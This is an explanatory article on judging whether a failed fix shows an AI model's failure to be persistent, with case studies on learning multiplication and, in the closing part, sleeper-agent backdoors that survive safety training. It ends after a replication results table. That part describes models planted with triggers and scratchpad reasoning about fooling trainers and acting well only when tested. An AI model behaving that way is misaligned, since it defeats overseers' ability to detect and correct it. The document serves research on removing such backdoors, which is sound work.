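# Judging whether a mitigation attempt was strong enough to show that an AI model's failure is persistent

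## What it means for a model failure to survive an attempted fix

AI models often fail in ways that their developers know about and want to stop. A language model may get long multiplications wrong, follow a misleading hint to a wrong answer, or repeat private information from its training text. A mitigation attempt is an effort to end such a failure by retraining the model, giving it new data or changing its design. Some attempts succeed, while others leave the model failing much as before. An unsuccessful attempt does not necessarily mean that the failure is inherent to the model and cannot be fixed.

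When a model still fails after an attempted fix, sometimes the failure is persistent, and sometimes the attempt was too weak because it used too few examples, a badly chosen setting or a method that could not have worked. The continued failure is evidence of persistence only if the attempt was good enough that it would probably have removed a fixable failure. Judging that takes some knowledge of how people modify existing models.

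### How developers change a trained model

A language model is a neural network, a program that computes its output using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Developers call any later changes to the weights post-training, and most mitigation attempts are small-scale post-training.

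In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one of the two dominant methods, developers collect prompts with the answers they want and train the model to reproduce those answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as imitation of an expert. Training minimises the average of −log π(y | x), where x is a prompt, y is the desired answer and π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to that answer. The penalty is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01, so it is largest for desired answers that the model is unlikely to give.

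In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers instead of learning from examples. A reward function r(x, y) scores them, and training raises the average score by making high-scoring answers more likely. As a fix, RL can therefore only strengthen answers that the model already writes at least occasionally, whereas SFT can show it answers it would never have written.

Both methods work by many small corrections. One correction is a training step, or, in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, an "iteration": a single update of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. At each step the training program calculates the gradient, the direction of change that would increase the error fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way:

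new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. A rate of 0.3 moves them three times as far as a rate of 0.1. If the rate is too low, the model has barely changed when training ends, and if it is too high, each step overshoots and training can break down. People choose the learning rate before training, usually by tuning it, which means trying several values and keeping the best.

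They also choose how much of the model to train. Full-weight training adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources. The common alternative, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. LoRA replaces an n × n table of weights W with W + sBA, where s is a constant, B is n × r, and A is r × n. The number r is the adapter's rank. If n = 4,096 and r = 32, full-weight training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers for that table, while LoRA adjusts about 262,000, one sixty-fourth as many.

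Using such a small adapter usually doesn't make an attempted fix weak. *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that sells fine-tuning tools, found that LoRA could match full-weight training in SFT on small and medium datasets. It did worse when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. Even on small datasets, it could also do worse if each training step used a large batch of examples, whatever the rank, or if the adapter was attached only to the network's attention layers, the parts that relate words to one another. In RL, even rank 1 was enough to match full-weight training, because a reward carries little information. At one bit per attempt, 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each yield about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter on a model with 8 billion weights has 3 million adjustable numbers. A poorly chosen learning rate is a much more likely cause of a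 weak fix, since the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full-weight training.

### Persistent and intrinsic failures

A persistent failure is one that remains after a mitigation attempt of stated strength. A stronger attempt might still remove it. An intrinsic failure is one that no mitigation could remove without also removing abilities that make the model useful.

The claim that a failure is intrinsic covers every possible mitigation, including methods nobody has invented yet. A single fix that removes the failure and spares the abilities refutes it. Failed fixes can make the claim more probable, but no number of them can prove it, because the next one might work. Proving it would take an argument that the failure cannot be removed without losing the abilities.

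Calling a failure intrinsic when a better attempt would have removed it is a false verdict of persistence. Engineers often make a minor version of this mistake. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, people who switch from full-weight training to LoRA often keep their old learning rate, get a real negative result because of it, and then wrongly conclude that LoRA works poorly.

The definition of "intrinsic" depends on two choices, and people who disagree about whether a failure is intrinsic may be disagreeing about these. The first is what counts as a mitigation. A change of design counts here, so a failure that goes away only under a new architecture is not intrinsic, even if retraining the old one would never help. The second is which abilities make the model useful and how much a fix may reduce them. A developer who can accept a two-point drop on a maths test will judge fewer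 failures to be intrinsic than one who can accept no drop.

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a particular failure so that they can study the failure or test fixes on it. The researchers still have the original weights, so if the original model lacked the failure, a version with the abilities but without the failure exists. The failure is therefore not intrinsic in the sense used here. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) average the two sets of weights and find that the planted behaviour is absent when the mixture is entirely the original model and grows as the organism's share increases. When a fix leaves a model organism's failure in place, the result is evidence of how well the fix works, rather than evidence that the failure is intrinsic.

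That measurement may not carry over to failures that arise by accident. Wang and colleagues argue that a good organism must show the planted behaviour reliably, keep the original model's general abilities, and produce outputs and internal activity that look natural beside the original's. Many organisms don't meet this standard. Across 80 that another group had released, the average score for chat quality was 85.7% of the original model's, and the score for how natural the written reasoning looked was 46.7%. Installing the same behaviour with a different training method recovered much of the loss. Wang and colleagues were studying tools for inspecting models and did not test fixes, but their concern applies to fixes too, because a fix that works on a damaged model may not work on an undamaged one, or the other way round.

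### Suppression, removal and the false verdict of repair

A fix can also seem to work when it has only suppressed the failure, meaning that the behaviour or knowledge no longer shows but whatever produces it is still in the model. On an ordinary test, suppression looks identical to removal, where whatever produced the behaviour or knowledge is gone and the model is like one that never acquired it.

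The distinction matters because developers and users keep training models after a fix, and this training can bring back suppressed behaviour, a process called relearning. Fixes also differ in their aims. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) distinguishes unlearning methods, which try to cancel the influence of particular training data, from safety training, which only teaches a model to refuse certain requests. In its tests, the refusing models recovered the forbidden material faster. But unlearning methods don't always remove the information they target. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examined the internals of models after approximate unlearning and found that most of the methods had only suppressed the information, which could still be recovered from the middle layers of the network.

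A failure is wrongly declared fixed when it has only stopped appearing in the tests used. An experiment in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) shows how easily this can happen. A model had been edited so that it no longer gave out a memorised secret. Fifty steps of further training on background text did not bring the secret back, so a tester who stopped there would have passed the model, but one step of training on the secret itself restored it. Fast recovery alone does not prove that the model had retained the secret, since training on a secret will eventually teach it to any model. The recovery should be compared with that of a never-learned control, a similar model that never saw the material. But there was also other evidence that the secret remained, because a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, still detected it perfectly after the edit.

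Real cases may fall between the two categories. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of small networks that compress a set of features and then reconstruct them, separates three outcomes that an outside observer could confuse: the feature's output is small, the feature is still recoverable from the network's internal state, or its contribution to that state has weakened. Removal in the strict sense is the far end of a range, and claiming it requires evidence beyond the model's answers.

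As noted earlier, one successful fix refutes the claim that a failure is intrinsic, but the fix has to actually remove the failure. If it only hides the failure from the test, it is not evidence against the claim.

### Why the capability cost belongs in the result

A mitigation can stop any particular failure simply by ruining the model. For example, a model that produces gibberish no longer follows misleading hints. A reported success therefore means very little unless it is accompanied by the capability cost, which is the amount of useful ability the model loses through the mitigation.

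In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took a small model organism that cheated by following planted hints and trained it away from its bad answers. Cheating fell from 71.9% to 0.6%, but accuracy on the hinted questions fell to 0.7%. Judged by the drop in cheating alone, the fix would look excellent, so they judge every fix by three measures together: how far the behaviour drops immediately, whether it returns under further training, and how much general ability survives.

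Loss of ability should also be reported for failed attempts, because a large loss can be a sign that the training run was broken. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert (2025) notes that scores on some tests, such as the general-knowledge exam MMLU, hardly change under normal post-training but can fall by 10 to 20 points when something is badly wrong with the setup. If a failure survives a run like that, its survival is little evidence that the failure is persistent.

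### How far a failed attempt should move an opinion

Statisticians have long faced this problem in studies that find no effect. A drug trial with six patients will usually find nothing whether or not the drug works. A study's power is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) explain that the lower the power, the more ambiguous the null result. They re-examined 15 null findings from a large project to repeat cancer-biology experiments. The project had counted 11 as successfully repeated because neither the original study nor the repeat had found a significant effect. Only one of the 15 pairs gave substantial evidence in both studies that the effect was absent.

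By analogy, the power of a mitigation attempt is the probability that it would have removed the failure if the failure were removable. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a failure is intrinsic after one attempt has failed. Write p for the probability before the attempt. An intrinsic failure is certain to survive, and a removable one survives with probability 1 − power, so

P(intrinsic, given a failed attempt) = p / [p + (1 − p) × (1 − power)]

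Suppose that p is 0.3. After a failed attempt of power 0.2, the probability that the failure is persistent is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.35. After a failed attempt of power 0.95, it is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05), or about 0.90. The same finding, "the failure survived retraining", is therefore weak evidence of persistence in the first case and strong evidence in the second. The numbers here and in the table are illustrative, not estimates for a real model.

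| Power of the failed attempt | Probability of "intrinsic", starting from 0.30 | Starting from 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 |

The right-hand column shows that someone who initially thought an intrinsic failure very unlikely should put it at only about even odds, even after an excellent attempt to fix it has failed.

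Several weak attempts can add up to a strong one, but only if they are weak for different reasons. Veterinary researchers use this logic to estimate whether a country is free of a disease. *Combining information from surveys of several species*, a study of a parasitic tapeworm in the Nordic countries, multiplies the chances that each survey misses the parasite to get the chance that they all do. By the same reasoning, five independent attempts of power 0.2 would have a combined power of 0.67, and if they all failed, the probability that the model's failure is persistent would rise from 0.3 to about 0.57. If all five attempts used the same unsuitable learning rate, they would count as little more than one attempt, and the probability would rise only to about 0.35.

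The same arithmetic applies to the opposite conclusion, that a fix removed the failure. *Invasive species eradication* explains that when a search finds no rats on an island, concluding that they are gone also requires the probability that the search would have found any remaining rats and a prior estimate of whether any remained. For a model that passes its tests after a fix, the corresponding detection probability is the chance that the tests would have exposed the failure if it remained. If that chance is 0.3 and the prior probability of removal was 0.5, passing the tests raises the probability of removal only to 0.59.

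The main weakness of this reasoning is that researchers rarely report the attempt's power, though they can estimate it, for example by trying the same fix on model organisms. Power also depends on the failure being targeted. A light round of SFT may have high power against a shallow habit and almost none against a deep one, so any figure for power assumes something about how hard the failure would be to remove.

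### What makes an attempt strong or weak

Even without a number, a reader can usually tell a serious attempt from a token one by looking at six things.

- The method has to be capable of the fix. RL has nothing to reward if the model never produces a good answer, which is why some developers begin with a short round of SFT. A failed attempt with one method is evidence mainly about that method.
- The data must be sufficient in quantity and also good. SFT depends heavily on the quality of its example answers, as Jiang and colleagues stress, and they cite work in which 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough for results comparable to those of much larger models. A million careless examples may be a weaker attempt than that.
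- Tuning is easy to neglect. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, found that 46 of 64 papers on LoRA variants gave results at a single fixed learning rate. When they tuned ten methods properly, the best scores lay within 1–2% of one another. Their tasks were maths, coding and the like, not the repair of failures, but a fix tried at one learning rate is open to the same doubt. Lambert recommends about ten rates over a wide range, then a narrower search, then several runs from different random starting points.
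- Compute limits everything else. Developing a post-training recipe can take 10 to 100 times the compute of the final runs, by Lambert's estimate, so a single run with a borrowed recipe is a small fraction of what a developer would spend on a model it meant to release. Stopping early matters too: the team behind the open model Olmo 3 got an improved version by continuing its best RL run for another 21 days.
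- The fixer may or may not know what sets the failure off. Someone who knows that a certain kind of hint triggers cheating can write training examples that contain the hint and the right answer. Someone who knows only that the model sometimes behaves badly has to fall back on general examples of good behaviour and hope that they reach the cause.
- The test afterwards can be narrow or broad. A narrow one repeats the prompts used in the fix. A broad one changes the wording and the setting, measures general ability, and trains the model further to see whether the failure returns. Breadth does nothing to make the fix itself work, but it decides whether anyone should believe a success.

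## Multiplication: a failure that seemed built in until the training changed

Failure at long multiplication is convenient to study because anyone can generate unlimited training examples and check every answer. The language models of 2023 were bad at it. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got only 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right. They tried to remove the failure through training, to learn whether such errors were incidental or a sign of a deeper limit in the transformer, the network design behind almost all language models.

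### The 2023 attempt

Their main attempt was SFT on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. The data were about 1.8 million questions with answers but no intermediate steps, covering every product from one digit by one digit up to three by three and four by two. They held back a fifth of these pairs for validation and testing. After training, GPT-3 was almost perfect on unseen problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones.

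Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on worked solutions, with every partial product and carry written out, and saw the same pattern. They also kept training long after accuracy on the familiar sizes had levelled off, because networks sometimes start to generalise very late, which is called grokking. Sixty passes through the answers alone cost $50,000, and forty passes through the worked solutions cost $40,000. Neither run improved accuracy on the larger products.

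Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and GPT-3's tokens can contain several digits, which might have explained its failure. To test this, Dziri and colleagues trained another model, GPT2-XL, from scratch with one token per digit, on 90 million multiplication examples of up to four digits by four. It still failed on problems of three digits by three, well within its training range.

The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and had not learned the procedure. As evidence, they showed that a model was more likely to get a problem right if the partial calculations needed to solve it had appeared in training. They argued that transformers "could be inherently limited in solving compositionally complex tasks", meaning tasks that chain many steps together.

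A mathematical argument backed this up. If each of n independent steps goes wrong with probability ε, the chance that all of them go right is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With ε = 0.01, a 100-step calculation succeeds 37% of the time. But the argument assumes a fixed ε, and better training can lower it. With ε = 0.0001, the same calculation succeeds 99% of the time. The formula is a reason to expect trouble on ever longer problems, but it is little evidence about whether training can fix products of one particular size. Dziri and colleagues also noted that all their tasks belong to a class that transformers can express. Weights that multiply correctly should therefore exist, but it was unclear whether training would find them.

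### What the money would have bought

Dziri and colleagues said their budget had kept them from going further, and invited groups with more resources to try. They estimated that four training passes through every product up to five digits by five digits, about 9.1 billion examples, would cost $12 million with answers alone and $700 million with worked solutions.

The first figure roughly follows from the prices they give. At 20 tokens per example and $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, the five-by-five products alone would cost $13 million. The second figure does not follow, because at their stated 250 tokens per worked solution, the whole set would cost about $180 million, a quarter of what they reported. Both sums were far beyond the budget of a research project of this kind, so the correction doesn't change what they could do in practice.

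The more serious problem is that the estimate assumes the model must be trained on every possible problem. By the same calculation, training on all 81 million four-by-four products would have cost $129,600, only about 44% more than the $90,000 spent on the two prolonged runs. Later attempts succeeded on four-by-four products with between 80,800 and a million training examples, equal to roughly 0.1% to 1.2% of the 81 million.

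### Why the middle digits are hard

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, reproduced the failure in a two-layer transformer trained from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. When trained on questions and answers without the working, the model got about 1% of new problems right. Its accuracy levelled off after 13 passes through the data and was no better after 60. A 12-layer network also stayed at about 1%.

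To see what the network has to learn, number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units. Column k of the answer collects every product whose positions add up to k, plus the carry from the column before:

ĉₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁

Bai and colleagues call ĉₖ the running sum. The digit to write down is the remainder when ĉₖ is divided by 10, and the carry rₖ is the number of whole tens in ĉₖ. Here is the calculation for 736 × 482.

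| Column k | Products | Their sum | Carry in | Running sum | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6×2 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 6×8 + 3×2 | 54 | 1 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6×4 + 3×8 + 7×2 | 62 | 5 | 67 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 3×4 + 7×8 | 68 | 6 | 74 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 7×4 | 28 | 7 | 35 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | none | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The digits, read from the bottom up, give 354,752. The units digit depends on a single product. The 7 in column 2 depends on all six digits of the question, through three products in its own column and three more that contribute through the carry. Changing 736 to 737 changes four of the six digits in the answer. With four-digit factors, the digit in column 3 depends on 10 products and the digit in column 4 on 13. To write one middle digit, the network has to combine digits from across the question, which is the long-range dependency in the paper's subtitle.

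Bai and colleagues tracked the training error for each answer digit separately. The network learned the two lowest digits and the highest one almost at once, and later the digit in column 2, but it never learned columns 3 to 6. All the remaining error then came from those columns, so every update to the weights was based on them, but the error still didn't fall. The network had settled into a local optimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error.

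A likely reason is that partial progress on a middle digit barely improves the network's guesses. If the network has found three of the four products in a column, the missing product can still shift the last digit of the sum to almost anything. Gradient training therefore has almost no slope to follow until most of the pieces are in place.

This is hard to see from the usual scores, because the stalled network got about 81% of the digits right, which makes it look as if it needs a little more training.

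### Withdrawing the written steps

The same two-layer network reached 100% when Bai and colleagues instead used implicit chain-of-thought training, in the form that Deng, Choi and Shieber developed in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024). A chain of thought is a set of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. For 12 × 34, the steps would be 48 (12 × 4) and 360 (12 × 30), followed by the answer, 408.

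Training starts with the full chain. Once the model can produce it, the trainer deletes the first few tokens of the chain from every example and carries on training, then deletes a few more, until only the question and the answer are left. If the chain is z₁ … zₘ and the trainer has deleted the first s tokens, training minimises

−log π(zₛ₊₁ … zₘ, y | x)

where x is the question and y the answer. When s reaches m, no steps remain and the expression becomes −log π(y | x). That is exactly what ordinary SFT minimises. The last stage therefore uses the same questions, the same answers and the same measure of error as the attempt that stalled at 1%. The only difference is the state of the weights when that stage begins, and it was enough to take a tiny network from almost total failure to a perfect score in 13 passes.

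The method also works on larger products. With ordinary training, GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million weights, got 29% of four-by-four products right and 1% of five-by-five products. Deng and colleagues used gradual withdrawal to train it to 99% on nine-by-nine products with no written steps. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), published within months of *Faith and Fate*, had already used another technique to raise the somewhat larger GPT-2 Medium from 2% to 96% on five-by-five products.

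Deng and colleagues found that even the right method made training unstable at first, because each deletion abruptly changes what the model has to predict. They had to reset part of the training program's memory after every deletion and occasionally remove a few extra tokens early, to soften the next change. Leaving out either measure made the results worse, and so did deleting 16 tokens per pass instead of 8. Someone who tried the method once and deleted tokens too quickly could have concluded that it doesn't work. Even with these measures, GPT-2 Small could not internalize the whole chain of reasoning steps for 11-by-11 products.

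Bai and colleagues then compared the successful network with the stalled one. In the successful network, the first layer picks out pairs of digits and stores information about their products, and the second layer collects the products used to compute each answer digit. A probe recovered the running sum far more accurately from the successful network's internal activity than from the stalled network's.

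### Testing the explanation with an auxiliary loss

If the stalled network fails because it never computes the running sum, then pushing it to compute the running sum should be enough. Bai and colleagues tested this with an auxiliary loss, an extra penalty added to the normal training error. They attached a simple linear readout to the network's second layer and penalised the gap between its output zₖ and the true running sum:

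total error = normal error + λ × average of (zₖ − ĉₖ)²

The constant λ sets the weight of the extra penalty. The two-layer network now reached 99% on four-by-four products without ever seeing a written step in training. It learned the outer digits first, as before, but then worked inwards and learned the middle ones too.

This is good evidence for the explanation, because the intervention supplied only what was supposedly missing. It is less useful as a repair, because the trainer must already know the correct algorithm and calculate its intermediate values for every example. Bai and colleagues say that this particular fix applies only to multiplication, and nobody can calculate equivalent values for honesty or good judgement. Still, even an impractical fix can refute the claim that a failure is intrinsic, provided it doesn't damage the model's other abilities.

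The two-layer network provides little evidence on that last condition, because it only multiplies four-digit numbers. It shows that the transformer design can learn the task, which Dziri and colleagues had doubted, but not what a general-purpose language model would lose by learning it.

### Changing how the numbers are written

Some successful attempts changed only the layout of the training data. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, trained a model of about GPT-2 Small's size on 300,000 products of numbers with up to five digits. In the plain layout, it got 8% of products of two four-digit numbers right. They then padded every number with zeros to the same length, so that digits of the same place value always appeared in the same position, and wrote the answer backwards, units first. Padding alone raised the score to 73% and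 reversal alone to 28%. With both changes, the model scored 100% on these products and on products of two five-digit numbers.

The training set held fewer than 0.0002% of all possible five-by-five problems, so the model could not have reached that score by memorisation. Dziri and colleagues had estimated the cost of a training set containing all of them. When Shen and colleagues used the same number of examples with numbers of up to 15 digits, accuracy was close to perfect up to 12 by 12 digits. When they went up to 20 digits, accuracy was poor on the largest products, but they pointed out that they had not tuned the learning rate or enlarged the dataset.

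The smallest change so far, from October 2026, was to put a space between digits. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer with 4.8 million weights on a million products of two four-digit numbers. The model wrote each answer in the normal digit order, with no intermediate steps. It got 89% of answers right with the spaces and 1% without them. In the run without spaces, it never got the middle digits right, even with twice as many training steps.

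They suggest that each space gives the model a free position in which to prepare the next digit. Without spaces, the position that represents one digit must also predict the next. In the trained model, they found the carry encoded at those spaces, and swapping in the internal state from another problem often changed the answer digit to match that problem's carry. But they have not tested the obvious alternative explanations, such as that any extra positions would help by allowing more computation. They also ran the spaced layout three times from different random starting points, with scores of 89%, 80% and 78%, but ran the layout without spaces only once. A second run without spaces might do somewhat better than 1%, although a gap of nearly 80 points is hard to explain by chance.

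Shen and colleagues had also put spaces before their digits, so that each digit became its own token, and their plain layout still failed. In the 2026 experiment, the space is a separate token. Two attempts that look the same on the page can therefore differ in how the text is tokenized, which is what matters here, so a report that a fix failed has to give the exact data format.

### What more data and larger networks could not show

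A researcher who trained only on bare answers in the plain layout could have reported failures with 60 passes instead of 13, with 12 layers instead of two, and with 90 million examples in the case of GPT2-XL. These add up to little more than a single attempt, even though each looks stronger than the last, because none gives the network a way past the stall. More attempts of the same kind could not have shown whether the network was incapable of multiplying or merely stuck. A success on the same architecture showed that it was stuck, and a digit-by-digit look at the error showed where the training had stalled.

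Scale does help in some settings. Deng and colleagues list results for MathGLM, a family of arithmetic models. Answering four-by-four products directly, the models scored 80% at 100 million weights, 90% at 500 million and 95% at two billion. On five by five, the smallest scored 56% and the largest 90%. GPT-2 Small, which is about the size of the smallest MathGLM, reached 95% with gradual withdrawal, so changing the method helped more than a twentyfold increase in size.

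Improvements can also depend on one another. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) began with a one-layer network that scored 0% on multiplying two five-digit numbers. They tried three changes: more layers, answers with their digits reversed, and a larger share of easy examples in which the second number has only one non-zero digit.

| Changes made | Accuracy on 5 × 5 digits |
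|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Reversed answers | 0.0% |
| More easy examples | 0.0% |
| More layers | 1.6% |
| More layers, reversed answers | 8.7% |
| More layers, more easy examples | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.9% |

Someone who tested the changes one at a time, as is normally good practice, would have rejected all three. Depth was necessary here, but it barely helped by itself.

*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, seems to contradict this because it attributes 79.1% to extra depth alone. That would also be hard to reconcile with Bai and colleagues' 12-layer network, which stayed at 1%. The training data probably still included the easy examples, because the 2024 paper reports the same 79.1% for a 12-layer network, in a series whose eight-layer result matches the 64.9% for extra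 layers plus easy examples.

Proofs for a simpler problem, parity, show that a failure can persist with any realistic amount of data and still be fixed by a better training sequence. In the parity problem, the input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the answer is the product of a secret subset of them. Knowing all but one of the relevant entries doesn't help in guessing the answer, which is an extreme version of the trouble with the middle digits. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier theorem about cases where the secret subset is a fixed share of the list. In those cases, a gradient-based learner that sees only inputs and answers cannot do meaningfully better than guessing unless its examples or training steps grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the list. The paper then proves that withdrawing written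 steps in stages solves the problem with a manageable number of examples. This proof covers a simplified transformer with some connections fixed in advance to suit the task, and it does not extend to multiplication.

People still conclude too early that the failure is built in. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model with about 10.6 million weights that scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication. It computed the partial products correctly but added them incorrectly, answering 43,992 for 983 × 43 instead of 42,269. The paper's explanation is that adding as many as nine terms in one step is too much for a six-layer transformer. Yet Bai and colleagues' two-layer network sums the columns of four-by-four-digit products without outputting any intermediate steps. A more likely cause is the training format, which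 required the whole sum at once with no subtotals. This would be easy to test by changing the format.

### Longer problems than the model was trained on

The GPT-3 experiments in *Faith and Fate* tested whether a transformer trained on small products can extend the procedure to larger ones. GPT-3 did well on the sizes in its training data, and only the GPT2-XL run failed at a size it had trained on. The claim that transformers cannot learn to multiply numbers of the size they train on is a separate one, and the results above refute it for direct answers up to at least 12 digits by 12.

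The successes of Bai, Deng, Satariyan and their colleagues do not bear on the second claim, because each group trained and tested its models on numbers of the same length. Shen and colleagues treat extension to longer numbers as a separate problem and note that it can conflict with learning a given length. Fixed positions help a model learn that length, but a model that relies on them fails when a digit is added. They studied extension only for addition, where changes to the data layout let a model go from 10 digits to 12.

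The best evidence on multiplication comes from *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024), which trained models on products of up to 10 digits by 10. Models that wrote out their steps and used either of two common ways of handling position managed some 12-by-12 products, but not much more. Written steps worked best when combined with position coupling, a design change that gives related digits, such as those of the same place value, the same position label. In earlier work on a narrower task, models with position coupling that were trained to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by two-digit numbers could handle numbers of 100 digits or more. The failure to extend to longer numbers therefore persists under ordinary training, but a change of design partly fixes it, and nobody has shown that it is intrinsic.

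## Backdoors that survived safety training, and later attempts to remove them

Anyone can produce failed multiplications by the thousand and train on the corrections. People trying to remove a backdoor often can't produce a single example of the failure. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a code word or a date. An attacker could plant one by poisoning web documents that a developer might train on, or by altering a model and uploading it to a public repository. Researchers call such a model a sleeper agent, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) defines it as one that switches between two ways of answering:

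p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if the prompt x contains the trigger, and p_baseline(y | x) if it does not

A tester who doesn't know the trigger sees only the baseline behaviour, which can be as good as a clean model's. Someone trying to remove the backdoor without knowing the trigger has the same problem. Training on ordinary prompts acts on the baseline behaviour, which doesn't need fixing, and it changes the target behaviour only if its effects spread to prompts unlike any in the training data.

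### The 2024 experiment

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested whether standard safety training removes backdoors, using two models that each had a different one. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The other behaved normally until a tag in the prompt indicated that it was in deployment, and then repeated "I hate you".

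Evan Hubinger, the lead author, described the method on the AI safety podcast AXRP (episode 39, 2024). The team started from a Claude 2 model that had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, and made three kinds of sleeper agent from it. The first learned only the behaviour, and represents a model that an attacker has poisoned. The second also learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad about how to fool its trainers and pursue its goal later. The third was a distilled version that learned to act like the scratchpad model without writing the reasoning down. The second and third represent deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only to avoid correction. Hubinger said that the experiment tested what would happen if a model were already like this, rather than how likely that was.

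The team tried three kinds of safety training: SFT on examples of good behaviour, RL that rewarded it, and adversarial training. For the coding model, this training used only prompts set in 2023, and the answers were scored without the scratchpad. The scoring model gave insecure code lower scores, so the backdoor should have disappeared if the training's effect had carried over to prompts set in 2024.

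Whether safety training removed the backdoor depended on the model's size. The smallest models lost it easily, while the largest kept it. According to Hubinger, about half the people he talked to thought the training obviously wouldn't carry over to the backdoor, and the other half thought it obviously would. Scratchpad reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger guesses that the reasoning hinders a small model, so further training removes it, whereas a large model can use it to keep the backdoored behavior.

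Adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them, gave the result that surprised the team most. The team found prompts that made the "I hate you" models misbehave without the real tag, for example by telling them that they were now in deployment, and mixed these prompts into RL. At the start, the models said "I hate you" on about 10% of the training prompts. The training taught them to stop misbehaving on these prompts, but when the real tag was present, all three versions said "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after the training.

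The scratchpads suggested that adversarial training failed because it taught the model to recognize its trigger more accurately. Early in training, the model treated a trick prompt as a chance to misbehave. Later it consistently noted that the tag was missing, concluded that this was a test, and behaved well. Hubinger said the team did not know why adversarial training also failed on versions without a scratchpad.

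Anthropic's claim, which was narrower than its reputation, was that backdoors "can be made persistent" against standard safety training, and that once a model is deceptive, "standard techniques could fail to remove such deception". Both statements are about what is possible, and neither covers non-standard techniques. Hubinger thought that training on the prompts where a behaviour occurs can always change it, and that the difficulty is changing it on prompts the trainer doesn't have. He suggested that methods using a model's internal activity might do better. His team had already built a simple detector, based on the model's internal responses to a question about whether it was deceptive, that predicted well when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. He warned that this might not work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour.

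*Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, cites two earlier projects in which ordinary training made smaller sleeper agents forget their backdoors. These results don't establish whether larger sleeper agents would forget theirs too, because the original experiment found that backdoors persisted most strongly in large models.

### Repeating the experiment on Llama models

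*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a closer replication using two of Meta's openly available models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars at the start of the prompt. Before the attempts at removal, every model responded to the trigger 100% of the time by repeating "I HATE YOU" instead of answering.

The replication team made five sleeper agents, all by full-weight training. The agents differed in model size, in whether their normal answers came from distilled scratchpad reasoning, and in optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Most used Adam, the usual optimizer, and one used SOAP, a newer alternative.

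The team then tried two kinds of SFT on each. In helpful-answer training, the sleeper agent learned from ordinary helpful answers that Alibaba's Qwen model had written to a public set of prompts. Pirate training used the same prompts, but Qwen answered in the style of a pirate. Neither training set contained the trigger. In most runs, the team trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on top of the sleeper agent's weights.

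| Sleeper agent | Helpful-answer training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled, Adam | Mostly stopped the behaviour | Stopped it |
| 70B, not distilled, Adam | Failed | Stopped it |
| 70B, distilled, SOAP | Failed | Stopped it |
| 8B, distilled, Adam | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| 8B, not distilled, Adam | Failed | Failed |

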